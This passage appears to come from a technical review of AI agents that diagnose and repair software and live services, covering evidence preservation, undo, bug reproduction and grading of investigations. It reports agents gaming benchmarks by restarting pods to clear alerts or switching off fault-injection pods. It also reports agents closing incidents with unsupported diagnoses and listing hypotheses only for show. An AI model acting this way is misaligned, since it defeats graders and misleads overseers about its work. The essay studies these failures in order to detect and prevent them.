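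A bigger problem is that the rule can make an agent reverse a correct change. Clark and colleagues explain that in SREGym's metastable failures, correcting only the application's bad setting doesn't relieve the symptoms. An agent that predicted a full recovery would therefore put the bad setting back. It would do better to predict a more direct effect of the change. For example, if it lowers the retry limit from 30 to 2, it can check whether each request causes fewer retries, even if customers are still waiting.

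None of the Stratus experiments tests this rule, so it isn't clear whether the cleaner evidence would be worth the delay. The rule is probably easiest to justify when the agent can test changes on a small part of the system, where waiting does little harm and changes are easy to reverse.

### What undo can't bring back

Undo restores only what somebody saved, which may be a small part of what a change affected. Stratus could recreate a deleted checkout pod from its recorded settings, but it could not restore the pod's ten stuck connections or log entries that the system deleted during the test. The assumption that undo is exact is therefore false for much of the evidence a diagnosis needs.

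Before an agent makes a change, it has to save whatever it will need to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work at the same time, gives the example of a command that deletes a database and leaves nothing to rebuild it from. Each of its tools therefore has three parts. The first saves what a reversal will need, the second makes the change, and the third can reverse it. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as a payment or an email to an outsider, the system makes the agent wait until the agents ahead of it have finished.

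*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, the agent must have the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A log of the agent's actions might meet only the first requirement.

Restoring even a perfect copy can destroy work that other people have done in the meantime. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a whole file erased edits that someone else had made after the agent. Merging the versions preserved those edits when they were in separate paragraphs from the agent's, and the method stopped and deferred when the edits overlapped. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created could also delete a row that someone had since added, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent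 acted. Before restoring an old version of an object, a repair agent should therefore check that the object hasn't changed since the agent last modified it.

An agent may also not know whether its change took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents when a change succeeded but the connection dropped before the confirmation arrived. Agents that simply tried again caused duplicate effects, such as a second charge to a customer, in 53% of trials. The two models in that test were small, but commercial models also recovered from faults much less reliably than they completed ordinary tasks. In three of the 12 workflows, request keys prevented duplicates by letting the service recognise a repeated request.

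Repeating a command could spoil a diagnostic test. If a service has three copies and an agent asks for two more, loses the connection and asks again, it may add four. It would then compare the result with its prediction for adding two. Setting the total to five would be safer, because repeating that command has no further effect. If the agent can't set the total, it should check the current number of copies before it retries.

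Researchers have generally paid little attention to undoing agents' changes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state included a way to roll back. Rollback can also cause new damage, according to the survey. An agent that resumes from a checkpoint may word its earlier requests slightly differently, so outside services treat them as new and carry them out again.

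An experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, shows how a late repair can correct the result without removing the harm. They gave agents 32 tasks, such as processing a refund, and ran each task three times. In three quarters of the 96 runs, they deliberately introduced a mistake, such as selecting the wrong customer's order. Every update to an order left a permanent record, so an agent that changed the wrong order could correct it but couldn't erase the record of the change.

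| Setting | Correct final result | No unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Repair after the run | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Monitoring and repair during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% |
| The same, with the first mistake identified | 100.0% | 87.5% |

Repairing the result afterwards fixed almost every order but prevented none of the unsafe actions. Interrupting the agent during the run prevented most of them. In the remaining 12.5% of runs, the agent had already done something irreversible before the next monitoring checkpoint. The monitor caught all 72 faulty runs, but the researchers had introduced the mistakes, and real ones may be harder to spot.

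More frequent checkpoints would reduce that gap, but a checkpoint immediately before every action the agent can't reverse would be safer. For a repair agent, these actions include restarting a failing service whose memory nobody has saved.

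## Reproduce a software bug before editing the code

Changing source code doesn't seem to destroy evidence, because programmers keep the code in a version control system, usually Git, which stores every version they *commit* (save to the project's history). If an agent wrongly edits twenty files, one command restores the committed versions.

But the source is only part of what determines how a program behaves, and Git keeps much less of the rest.

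| Part of the baseline | What Git keeps | What to save before the first change |
|---|---|---|
| Committed source | Every version | Nothing more |
| Edits nobody has committed | Nothing | A commit or a copy |
| Installed packages | At most a list of versions | The exact version of each package, or an image of the whole environment |
| Database contents | Usually nothing | A copy of the test database |
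| Caches and build products | Usually nothing | A copy, if the bug might depend on them |
| Existing tests | The committed versions | Their results on the original code |

Build products are the compiled files that the computer runs. If an outdated one is causing the bug, an agent that rebuilds everything as a precaution will fix the bug but overwrite the file that caused it.

Git can restore tests that an agent has altered, but the agent may already have reported results from the altered versions. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bug-finding agents, therefore restores each project's original tests before grading.

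### A test that never failed

Suppose a shop in London stores order times in UTC, and its daily sales report takes each order's date directly from the stored time. London is an hour ahead of UTC in summer, so the report counts an order placed at 00:30 on 10 July under 9 July. Someone files a bug report saying that orders placed just after midnight sometimes appear on the wrong day.

An agent guesses that the time-zone package is out of date and upgrades it. It then edits the sales report to read stored times with a function from the new version. Finally, it writes a test that places an order at 00:30 on 10 January and checks that the report counts it under that date. The test passes, and the agent closes the bug.

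London's clocks match UTC in January, so this test would also have passed on the original code. The July orders are still on the wrong day. Running the test before the edit would have taken seconds and shown that it didn't reproduce the bug.

If the upgrade alone had fixed the bug, a reviewer who used Git to restore the old source would see even a proper July test pass, and might conclude that the bug never existed. But the reviewer would be running the old source with the new package, a combination nobody had used before. If the project accepts any recent version of the package, there may be no record of which version the agent replaced.

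### The order that works

A sounder procedure has five steps:

1. Make a clean copy of the original source, packages and test data, and leave it alone.
2. Write a test that fails on that copy, and check that it fails for the reported reason. A test with a misspelled file name fails too.
3. Locate the cause.
4. Make one edit, so that its effect doesn't mix with others.
5. Run the same test on both the old and the new code.

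If *s* is the test, *R* the original code and *R* ∘ *X* the code after edit *X*, the last step should give

exec(*s*, *R*) = fail and exec(*s*, *R* ∘ *X*) = pass.

Programmers call this a *fail-to-pass* test. The agent should also run the project's other tests, in case the edit broke something else.

The instructions for a repair agent in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) follow nearly the same order. The agent must confirm that the test fails on the buggy code before looking for the cause. If the test passes, the agent must reread the bug report and the test.

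In practice, the second and third steps overlap. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, had a model write 30 tests for each of 50 bugs. Telling the model which parts of the code were probably relevant raised the number of tests that reproduced the bug from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. *ReProAgent* (2026), a system for writing such tests, also did worse without its step for locating the bug. So an agent may well need to read the code before it can write a good test, and reading does no harm as long as the test fails before the first edit.

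A failing test alone doesn't reveal a bug's cause. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. All 19 agents failed to fix 12 bugs that needed only small changes. For these bugs, the best agents always found the right file and wrote fixes that passed the agents' own tests, but in ten cases they misjudged where or how broadly to change the code.

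One of these bugs was in the plotting library matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution on some screens. It saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the figure. The agent edited four files trying to stop the doubling, but the correct fix was three lines that saved the original value.

### Searching from an intact baseline

If an older version of the program worked, a failing test can help the agent find the cause. In *bisection*, the agent tests the commit halfway between a good version and a bad one. If the test fails there, the bug entered in the earlier half of the history, and otherwise in the later half. Each test halves the search, so 1,000 commits need at most ten tests. Git has a command that automates the search.

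Bisection works only if the test result depends on the commit alone. If the agent has upgraded a package and the new version makes the test fail everywhere, the search will identify the cause as the first commit after the one marked good. If the new version hides the bug, the test will pass everywhere and the search will identify the last commit instead. Very old commits may not run without old packages.

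Lieret and colleagues estimated when bugs had entered a project by finding the commit that had last changed the lines each fix modified. This method requires no tests, but it gives only a rough date. They then checked which bugs were really present by running tests that should fail without the fix and pass with it. Of 19,470 candidate bugs whose fixes and tests could be applied to the old code, only 9,057 met this standard, so the history alone was not enough to establish that a bug was present.

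*Delta debugging*, which Andreas Zeller developed in the late 1990s, narrows down a set of changes instead of a stretch of history. Suppose bisection leads to a commit that changed eight settings, and the failure needs both setting 2 and setting 7. The tool applies settings 1 to 4 to a clean copy and settings 5 to 8 to another, and neither copy fails. It then tries leaving out two settings at a time. The failure remains without 3 and 4, so the tool drops them, and then drops 5 and 6 for the same reason. It then tries leaving out single settings until only 2 and 7 are left and removing either one makes the failure disappear.

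Testing settings in combination finds joint causes that an agent would miss if it tried each setting alone. But every trial has to start from the same clean copy of the system. If one trial leaves rows in a database or files in a cache, the next trial's result may depend on those too. The same method can also reduce a large input file that crashes a program to the few lines that cause the crash.

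### Tests that fail only sometimes

Suppose a flaky test fails 30% of the time because of a real bug that depends on timing. An agent edits the code, runs the test five times and sees five passes. If the edit did nothing and the runs are independent, the chance of this is

0.7⁵ = 0.168, or about 17%.

| Passes in a row | Chance if the edit did nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 5.8% |
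| 9 | 4.0% |
| 13 | 1.0% |

If a bug makes a test fail 30% of the time, the agent needs nine passes in a row after an edit to bring the chance of a useless edit passing every run below 5%. An agent that reruns a failed test until it passes learns almost nothing, because a useless edit would pass at least once in three tries 97% of the time.

The calculation also requires knowing the 30% failure rate, which the agent can measure only on the original code. If the agent runs the test 20 times before editing and sees six failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. At 12%, the agent would need 24 passes rather than nine.

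Flaky tests are even more troublesome in bisection, since marking one faulty commit as good sends the search into the wrong half of the history. A search through 1,000 commits could test as many as ten faulty commits. With nine runs at each, the chance of marking at least one as good is up to 34%. Getting that below 5% takes at least 15 runs at each commit.

Lieret and colleagues ran every test ten times and discarded any that didn't pass all ten runs on code that should pass. Ten runs have a 97% chance of exposing a test that fails 30% of the time, but only a 40% chance of exposing one that fails 5% of the time.

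### Whether reproducing first leads to better repairs

Agents that investigate before they edit tend to fix more bugs. Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents and found that the number of bugs an agent fixed rose with how late it typically made its first edit (a correlation of +0.68, where +1 would be a perfect match). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to fix fewer bugs (−0.78). An agent using Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately on every task and fixed 15% of the bugs, while one using Claude Opus 4.5 waited about nine steps and fixed more than 78%.

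This is weak evidence that waiting helps, because those two models differ in many other ways. Each agent also began in much the same way on easy and hard bugs, so the researchers couldn't test whether the same agent did better when it waited longer. They conclude that the model is the main influence on both behaviour and success. One agent fixed 78% of the bugs while spending almost none of its steps on testing.

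Attempts to reproduce a bug often fail, too. Ceka and colleagues examined two agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, with 2024 models and found that their test scripts triggered the bug in only 41 to 57% of cases. For SWE-agent, 17 to 26% of patches passed the agent's own script but failed the benchmark's tests. The rate for Agentless was 4 to 5%, perhaps because Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps that includes reproduction. In *REAgent* (2026), only 13% of the tests that models wrote without special guidance both reproduced the bug and passed on the correct fix. REAgent's method raised this to between 23 and 46%.

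An agent can reproduce a bug and still misdiagnose it. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the web framework Django that two agents reproduced but misunderstood. Both built complicated repairs in the wrong part of the code. In another case, an agent couldn't reproduce the bug but worked out its cause by reading the code, although it ran out of steps before writing a fix.

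Experiments better show whether reproduction itself helps. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after secretly applying the correct fixes. The agents should have left the code alone, but they made unnecessary edits in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models:

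| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left fixed code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce it first, and change nothing if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

When told to reproduce the bug first, Sonnet tried to do so before editing in 70.0% of runs, up from 42.5%. It recognised more often that the bug was gone, but edited the code about as often as before. The agents needed to be told that making no change was acceptable. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents edit unnecessarily because they are trained on tasks that always require a change, which is one reason to reward them for gathering evidence.

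On the same bugs without the fix, none of the instructions clearly changed how many the agents repaired, so there is no good evidence here that reproducing a bug first leads to more successful repairs. Permission to make no changes also led agents to leave incomplete fixes alone more often. Sonnet wrongly did so in 81.3% of cases, up from 70.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 93.6%, up from 77.3%. An agent that tests only the part of a bug that has already been fixed will conclude that the code needs no changes.

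In the same study, Sonnet did better with an intact baseline. It left already fixed code alone in 65.0% of cases when it had the Git history and a ready-made environment, but in only 50.0% after the researchers removed both.

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) also found no clear effect on repairs. They told two models to write new test files and two others not to, then compared each model with its usual behaviour on all 500 bugs.

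| Model | Instruction | Change in bugs fixed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | −5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | −13 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | −9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove tests are useless, since the result for Kimi is compatible with a range from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Models could still run existing tests or short checks without creating a file. The experiment also didn't control whether a test came before the first edit or had ever failed. Many of the files couldn't have served as fail-to-pass tests because they contained far more statements that print values than check them.

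Neither experiment forced agents to reproduce a bug, and Sonnet ignored the instruction in about 30% of runs. A stricter experiment would block every edit until a test had failed on the original code. This should be feasible, since the coding system in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) already blocks edits to files the agent hasn't read. The block would need an exception for bugs that nobody can reproduce on demand.

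The number of bugs fixed also doesn't measure the full benefit of reproducing a bug first. Outside a benchmark, a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code is the best available evidence that the agent fixed the reported bug.

### When the code changes again

A passing test result applies only to the version of the code that the agent tested, and later edits can undo the repair. In SWE-sweep, agents had to find and fix as many of the 4,068 known bugs in 100 projects as they could, without bug reports. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs.

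Lieret and colleagues tested the code after every 20 actions in 400 of these runs. In 42 runs, a later change reintroduced at least one bug that the agent had already fixed. The agents usually recovered, and only 19 runs ended with fewer bugs fixed than at their best point. The agents had no access to the benchmark's tests, but they could have kept a test that reproduced each bug and run all of them after every later edit.

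Other people can change the code during a repair as well. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* with SWE-Touch, which adds simulated user edits to existing benchmarks. When an agent reached the relevant code, the system changed about seven lines and sent a message attributing the change to the user. The researchers had checked that even the correct fix would fail with these lines in place, so the agent had to notice and resolve the conflict.

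Across nine models and 200 bugs, the share of bugs fixed fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder. Harmless edits changed the average by only 0.1 points in the seven models tested, so the interruption itself didn't cause the drop. Among failed runs on bugs that the same model had fixed when working alone, 63.3% ended with the user's conflicting code still active.

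These edits were deliberately wrong, and real users' edits would usually help more. But when someone else changes the code, the agent still loses its baseline. What it read earlier may be out of date, and its last test result came from an older version. Telling the agents about the edit didn't consistently help them. Fan and colleagues' system detects outside changes by comparing a file's *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with a stored one. When the hashes differ, the agent should reread the file and rerun the test that reproduced the bug before editing anything else.

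## Check and reward the investigation as well as the repair

A reviewer can check a code fix by running a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Repairs to live services seldom come with a similar test, so graders tend to check only whether the service recovered. This can reward an agent for skipping the investigation.

### How outcome scores favour acting first

Clark and colleagues report that a script can "solve" eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting pods, because the restarts clear the alert without fixing the defect. The script scores 44% without diagnosing anything, not far below Stratus's 50%.

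Agents can also cheat more directly. In ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent can find and switch off the pods running the programs that inject the faults. SREGym hides these programs behind a proxy, and its grader inspects the live system instead of the alerts.

A stricter grader closes these loopholes, but it may still reward acting first. Suppose a training environment gives an agent 1 point if the service recovers and deducts 0.01 for each minute before the repair. By the earlier estimates for checkout, an immediate restart works 82.5% of the time, so it earns 0.825 points on average. An agent that spends a minute saving the system's state before the same restart earns 0.815. One that investigates for 15 minutes and then chooses a repair that works 95% of the time earns 0.80. Training on this score would teach the agent to restart immediately without saving the system's state.

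Checking the system again later makes the score fairer. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which compared ten benchmarks, credits a benchmark with testing durability only if it watches the repaired system for a stated time or restarts it. It credits InfraBench but not SREGym, which keeps traffic running during its check but doesn't describe a set period. A restart would be the wrong check for a connection leak, because it clears the leaked connections from the pool again. Watching works only if it lasts longer than the leak takes to refill the pool.

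### Auditing a trajectory

A reviewer can check an agent's investigation in five steps:

1. Label each action as a read or a write, according to its effect.
2. Mark the first write.
3. List the explanations that were still possible at that moment, given what the agent had seen.
4. For each claim in the agent's report, find the observation it rests on, and note whether the agent made that observation before or after the first write.
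5. Run the test that would have separated the explanations on the saved baseline.

Consider a longer version of the checkout incident. At 14:41, as soon as the alert fires, monitoring software saves the pool's counts, the database rows and a thread dump. The agent never opens them. Its trajectory has eight steps:

| Step | Time | What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:42 | Reads the log; no connection came free within 30 seconds | Read |
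| 2 | 14:43 | Reads the pool's counts; ten used, 34 requests waiting | Read |
| 3 | 14:44 | Tests the database's port; it accepts a connection | Read |
| 4 | 14:45 | Turns on detailed logging by changing an environment variable | Write |
| 5 | 14:47 | Reads the pool's counts; two used, nobody waiting | Read |
| 6 | 14:48 | Raises the pool's limit from ten to twenty | Write |
| 7 | 14:58 | Reads the error graph; no timeouts for ten minutes | Read |
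| 8 | 14:59 | Reports a connection leak and closes the incident | Report |

Step 4 is the first write, although the agent may have treated it as further inspection. Changing the variable makes Kubernetes replace the pod, which erases as much as a restart does. At that point, a leak, a slow database and a slow payment provider were all still possible. Step 3 had ruled out only a database that checkout couldn't reach.

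The report makes four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The pool ran out of connections | Step 2, before the first write | Supported |
| Checkout had leaked them | Steps 5 and 7, after the first write | Unsupported, since every explanation allows a recovery |
| The database was healthy throughout | Step 3 | Unsupported, since a slow database also accepts connections |
| The larger pool will prevent a recurrence | Step 7 | Unsupported, since the queue had cleared before step 6 |

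In the last step of the audit, the reviewer checks the saved rows to count how many of the ten connections had been idle for more than a minute. All ten were active, so the agent probably blamed the wrong component. Based on the earlier estimates, the probability of a leak is only 13% when the connections are active and the system then recovers.

If the rows had been idle, the diagnosis would probably have been right, but the verdicts in the table would be the same because the agent never looked at the rows. If nobody had saved the rows, the reviewer should record the cause as unknown, because calling the diagnosis wrong would be another unsupported claim.

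### Judging an agent on what it could have known

A reviewer who knows how an incident ended can easily judge the agent unfairly. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diviner*, describe an agent that investigates failures in Meta's infrastructure, and give the rule "Replay must preserve what was known at the time." When they replay an old incident to compare two versions of the agent, they supply the original alert, the saved tool responses and that day's configuration, but withhold the postmortem and the confirmed cause. The agent can look up similar incidents, but only in an archive that ends before the one it is investigating.

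In the checkout audit, the reviewer should therefore list the open explanations before looking at the saved rows. The agent shouldn't lose marks for evidence it couldn't get. If its database account couldn't see other users' sessions, the main problem was the account's permissions, although the agent could have asked for help.

Diviner also has strict rules about queries that return no results. A valid query that finds nothing can count as evidence, but only for the time and place it covered. A timeout or a refusal does not count as evidence, so an agent can't treat a timed-out log search as "no errors found".

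After an incident, a separate model gives Diviner's saved trajectory three scores. Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. The third score, groundedness, measures how well the evidence Diviner cited supports its claims and changes of mind, and a correct answer doesn't make up for unsupported reasoning. Diviner's average groundedness score was 80%.

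One of these scores can rise without the others. On the same set of incidents, Claude scored 11 percentage points higher for exact cause with Diviner's tools and procedures than without them (95% confidence interval 3 to 20). Its groundedness score was three points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Diviner advises engineers but can't change the system, so it can't contaminate the evidence with a hasty repair, and none of these scores measures that risk.

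### Scoring the evidence

Researchers have mostly graded diagnosis agents on their final answers because, as *Beyond Fault Localization* notes, they had no reference for what a good investigation looks like. Wang and colleagues wrote one for each of the 754 cases in Cloud-OpsBench.

In one case, a shop's currency service receives no traffic because it requires a label, env=production, that its pods lack. The reference divides the diagnosis into *milestones*, the facts an agent should establish:

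- M₁: no pods are connected to the service.
- M₂: the service requires env=production.
- M₃: the pods don't have that label.
- M₄: the application's configuration file shows both the requirement and the pods' labels.

A formula gives the combinations that complete the investigation:

M₁ ∧ [M₄ ∨ (M₂ ∧ M₃)].

The agent must establish M₁, and then either M₄ alone or both M₂ and M₃. The reference also lists every tool response that can establish each milestone. For M₃, the agent can list the pods with their labels, describe a single pod, or describe the deployment, so it doesn't have to copy an expert's commands. The references average three milestones per case and about three acceptable sets of evidence for each. Two practitioners reviewed every reference, and the team revised 9.4% of them.

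An unfinished investigation gets partial credit. Each "and" takes the average of its parts, and each "or" takes the best one. An agent that establishes M₁ and M₂ but never checks the pods' labels scores

[1 + max(0, (1 + 0)/2)] / 2 = 0.75.

A second score credits a milestone only if the agent has already met its prerequisites. Here, the agent should notice that the service has no pods before it examines the configuration, but it can establish M₂ and M₃ in either order.

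The agent in this example might still guess the right cause, and agents often did:

| Model and application | Correct diagnosis | Correct, but evidence incomplete | Evidence complete, but diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 68% | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 68% | 29.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 42% | 9.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 25% | 3.9% | 18.1% |

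Almost half of GPT-5's correct answers on OnlineBoutique lacked part of the evidence needed to support them. The much smaller Qwen model more often collected all the evidence it needed and then drew the wrong conclusion. A grader who checks only the answers would not know that the two models need different kinds of help.

The researchers read 100 of the correct but incomplete investigations, from three models, to check that their references weren't too strict. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source. In 22, it guessed between causes that it didn't have the evidence to tell apart. In the other five, it had found a valid route that the reference didn't include.

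In one incomplete case, an agent correctly blamed a slow product catalogue on a delay in the code, which contained a three-second pause. But the agent had never opened the source code and had seen only that response times had risen from about 2 milliseconds to about 4,000.

Experienced engineers also stop investigating once they find a telling error message, and they're often right. Wang and colleagues accept that an agent can reach the correct answer by elimination, but they withhold full credit because someone should verify the faulty setting before changing it. That requirement seems right for repairs that are hard to reverse, but perhaps too strict for those that take seconds to undo.

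The software around a model can make its investigations more complete. When both used GLM-5.1, the coding agent Codex gathered complete evidence in 83% of OnlineBoutique cases, compared with 68% for a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. The difference in accuracy was smaller (86% compared with 81%), and Codex used 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Showing agents three successful past investigations also helped on OnlineBoutique. Averaged over three models, the share of cases with complete evidence rose from 62% to 75%, and accuracy rose from 70% to 79%. On TrainTicket, the share with complete evidence rose from 40% to 46%, but accuracy fell from 58% to 56%.

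On a live system, this kind of scoring should count a reading only if the agent made it before any write that could have changed the answer. Cloud-OpsBench doesn't need this rule because its saved responses never change, so an agent that reads something too early can read it again later for full credit. On a live system, the agent might restart the service between the two readings, which could change the second one.

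Diagnosing a leak in checkout might require evidence of a full pool (M₁) and either connections that have been idle at the database for longer than any request has been running (M₂) or a thread dump showing no thread using a connection (M₃). The formula is M₁ ∧ (M₂ ∨ M₃). The eight-step trajectory established only M₁, so it scores 0.5. Nothing the agent read after step 4 could have raised that score.

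In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) label the causal path between the fault and the symptom. They know which fault was injected, so they can start there and verify each effect in turn until they reach the symptom, a method they call *forward verification*. An investigator normally has to work backwards from the symptom, which makes it easier to stop at a plausible but wrong cause.

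Across the benchmark's 500 cases and 11 models, agents found the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases on average. They named at least one correct service in 76.0%, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. So about one in five answers that named a correct service had no sound explanation. The method needs a known fault, so it can grade agents in a test environment but not in a real outage.

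### Rewarding the investigation in training

Scores like these could also train agents. Rewarding steps as well as answers is well established in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared models that learned to grade solutions from feedback on each step with models that learned only from whether the solution was right. Feedback on each step worked better at every amount of training data tested. But the value of a diagnostic query, unlike the correctness of a step in a proof, depends on which explanations are still open.

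*DataTrace* (2026) trains agents to find the source of errors in data systems. These systems record where each piece of data came from, so a program can derive the correct chain of reasoning and reward agents for following it. Most software bugs come with no such record.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, instead have a coding model judge its own attempts. The model tries each bug eight times, and an attempt earns a reward *R* of 1 if its patch passes the tests and 0 if not. Training then reinforces each attempt *i* according to its advantage over the other seven:

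*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (1/7) Σ_{j≠i} *R*ⱼ.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if one attempt nearly found the bug. The same happens if all eight succeed, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful diagnosis.

To separate the failed attempts, the model compares them in pairs. Its instructions include the question "Did it gather useful evidence or run discriminative checks?" The researchers turn these comparisons into a ranking, then give each failed attempt a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so it always earns less than a successful one. If the best of eight failed attempts gets +0.15, the worst gets −0.15 and the others get 0, the best one's advantage over the average of the other seven is 0.15 + 0.15/7, or about 0.17.

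The models fixed slightly more of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model and training steps | Reward for passing tests only | With judged investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9% with the smaller model, so the ranking seems to matter. Each figure averages three evaluations of a trained model, and the larger model's gain is within the variation between those evaluations. Judging lengthened training by about 20%.

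There is little sign that the reward taught the model to investigate before acting. The model viewed a relevant file before its first edit in 74.8% of attempts, up from 73.3%, and made that edit at step 5.2 on average instead of 5.3. This isn't surprising because the main version of the method ranks only failed attempts. A repair agent trained this way would still earn the full reward for restarting a system without investigating, as long as the restart worked.

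Wu and colleagues also tried ranking both successes and failures, and asked whether each successful attempt included checks to distinguish between plausible causes. The average share of bugs fixed was almost the same, at 33.1%, but the share fixed in at least one of three tries fell from 46.6% to 44.6%. Ranking successes may still be worthwhile for a repair agent, because the number of repairs doesn't measure how much evidence survives. Trainers could also change what counts as success, for instance by requiring that the service still be healthy an hour later and that the saved evidence support the diagnosis.

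### Hypotheses written for show

If a score rewards agents for listing rival hypotheses, they may learn to write a convincing list and then do what they would have done anyway. This could be worse than having no list, because a reviewer might trust a hasty restart more if it follows three plausible alternatives.

One precaution is to score only what the agent did. Wu and colleagues remove the model's thinking before the judge sees an attempt, and tell the judge to ignore confidence and writing style. Wang and colleagues give credit only for facts that appear in tool responses. But an agent can run commands just to look thorough. In Cloud-OpsBench, extra queries don't lower the milestone score, so an agent could run every tool and collect most of the milestones without understanding any of them. A separate efficiency score would expose this, but only if the trainer used it.

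The judge can also be unreliable. Wang, Liu and colleagues found in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that models trained to give correct judgments can reach them for the wrong reasons. Such a judge might prefer the better investigation in most test cases because it is longer, and agents would then learn to write longer investigations. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the judge saw the correct patch, so it may have favoured attempts that resembled the patch over those that gathered good evidence.

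A stronger check is to change the evidence and see whether the agent changes its diagnosis. A tester could replay the checkout incident twice, once with ten idle rows and once with ten active ones. If the agent blames a leak both times, the query result didn't affect its diagnosis, however well it described the alternatives. Saved incidents make this test easy to run, but the altered records must be consistent, since a thread dump from a leak would contradict the active rows. Trainers should also keep some of these altered incidents out of training, so that agents can't just learn to pass the test.

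### Saved incidents or live systems

Clark and colleagues recommend testing agents on live systems rather than on saved snapshots such as Cloud-OpsBench's. They argue that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs, because the agent can't probe the system and watch how it responds over time.

Wang and colleagues reply, in effect, that live tests don't give every agent the same incident. Even with identical settings, traffic, retries or where Kubernetes places a pod can make a fault more severe in one run than in another, so an agent that does better may simply have had an easier run. Repeating the runs gives reliable averages, but each one needs a clean system, a warm-up period and a check that the fault has appeared. Agents working from a snapshot still choose which tool to use and where to point it.

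Both methods are useful for most questions about diagnosis, but a snapshot alone can't show whether an agent contaminates evidence, because nothing the agent does can damage the snapshot. An agent trained only on snapshots would also learn to expect that evidence will always be there when it checks again.

SRE-Marathon comes closer to offering both, because it repeats the same schedule of faults on a live application. Tian and colleagues give agents 19 tools for inspecting and changing the system, and let the effects of each change persist. But with several faults active at once, it would be hard to tell which evidence a particular change had destroyed. An experiment on contamination should use the same live setup, but introduce one fault at a time and take snapshots of the system.

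### An experiment to measure contamination

The experiment would give the same agent the same faults under three rules:

| Group | When the agent may make its first write |
|---|---|
| Immediate | From the start |
| Capture | Once software has saved the minimum capture, after about a minute |
| Test | Once the capture is complete and the agent has run a discriminating test, or after ten minutes |

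Before running the query, the agent in the test group would write down what each explanation predicts. A program would unlock the write tools only if the predictions differ.

A restart should erase the evidence for half of the faults, such as a leak that fills a connection pool every 20 minutes, but not for the other half, such as a wrong port in a configuration file. Every fault must itself survive a restart, or the experiment would reward the restart loop. *Incident-Arena* also suggests checking that a known repair works for each problem and that doing nothing fails. Including a few healthy systems with misleading alerts would show whether any of the rules reduces unnecessary changes by agents.

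The researchers would score three results:

- **Diagnosis.** The agent submits a final diagnosis after the repair. A new agent, with read-only access and no knowledge of the first agent's reasoning, then diagnoses the original failure from the current system and any saved records. It must finish before the fault has time to return.
- **Recovery time.** Runs that never recover count as 30 minutes, the limit that SREGym uses, so that failures don't disappear from the average.
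- **Recurrence.** Simulated customers keep using the service for an hour after the repair, and the researchers record whether the failure returns.

The new agent's diagnosis is the most direct measure of contamination. If early writes destroy useful evidence, the new agent should do worse in the immediate group than in the capture group, mainly on faults whose evidence a restart erases. If it does worse by the same amount on faults whose evidence survives a restart, the cause is something else, perhaps that the capture is easier to read than a live system. If the test group's own diagnoses improve but the new agent's don't, the benefit comes from more careful thinking rather than better-preserved evidence.

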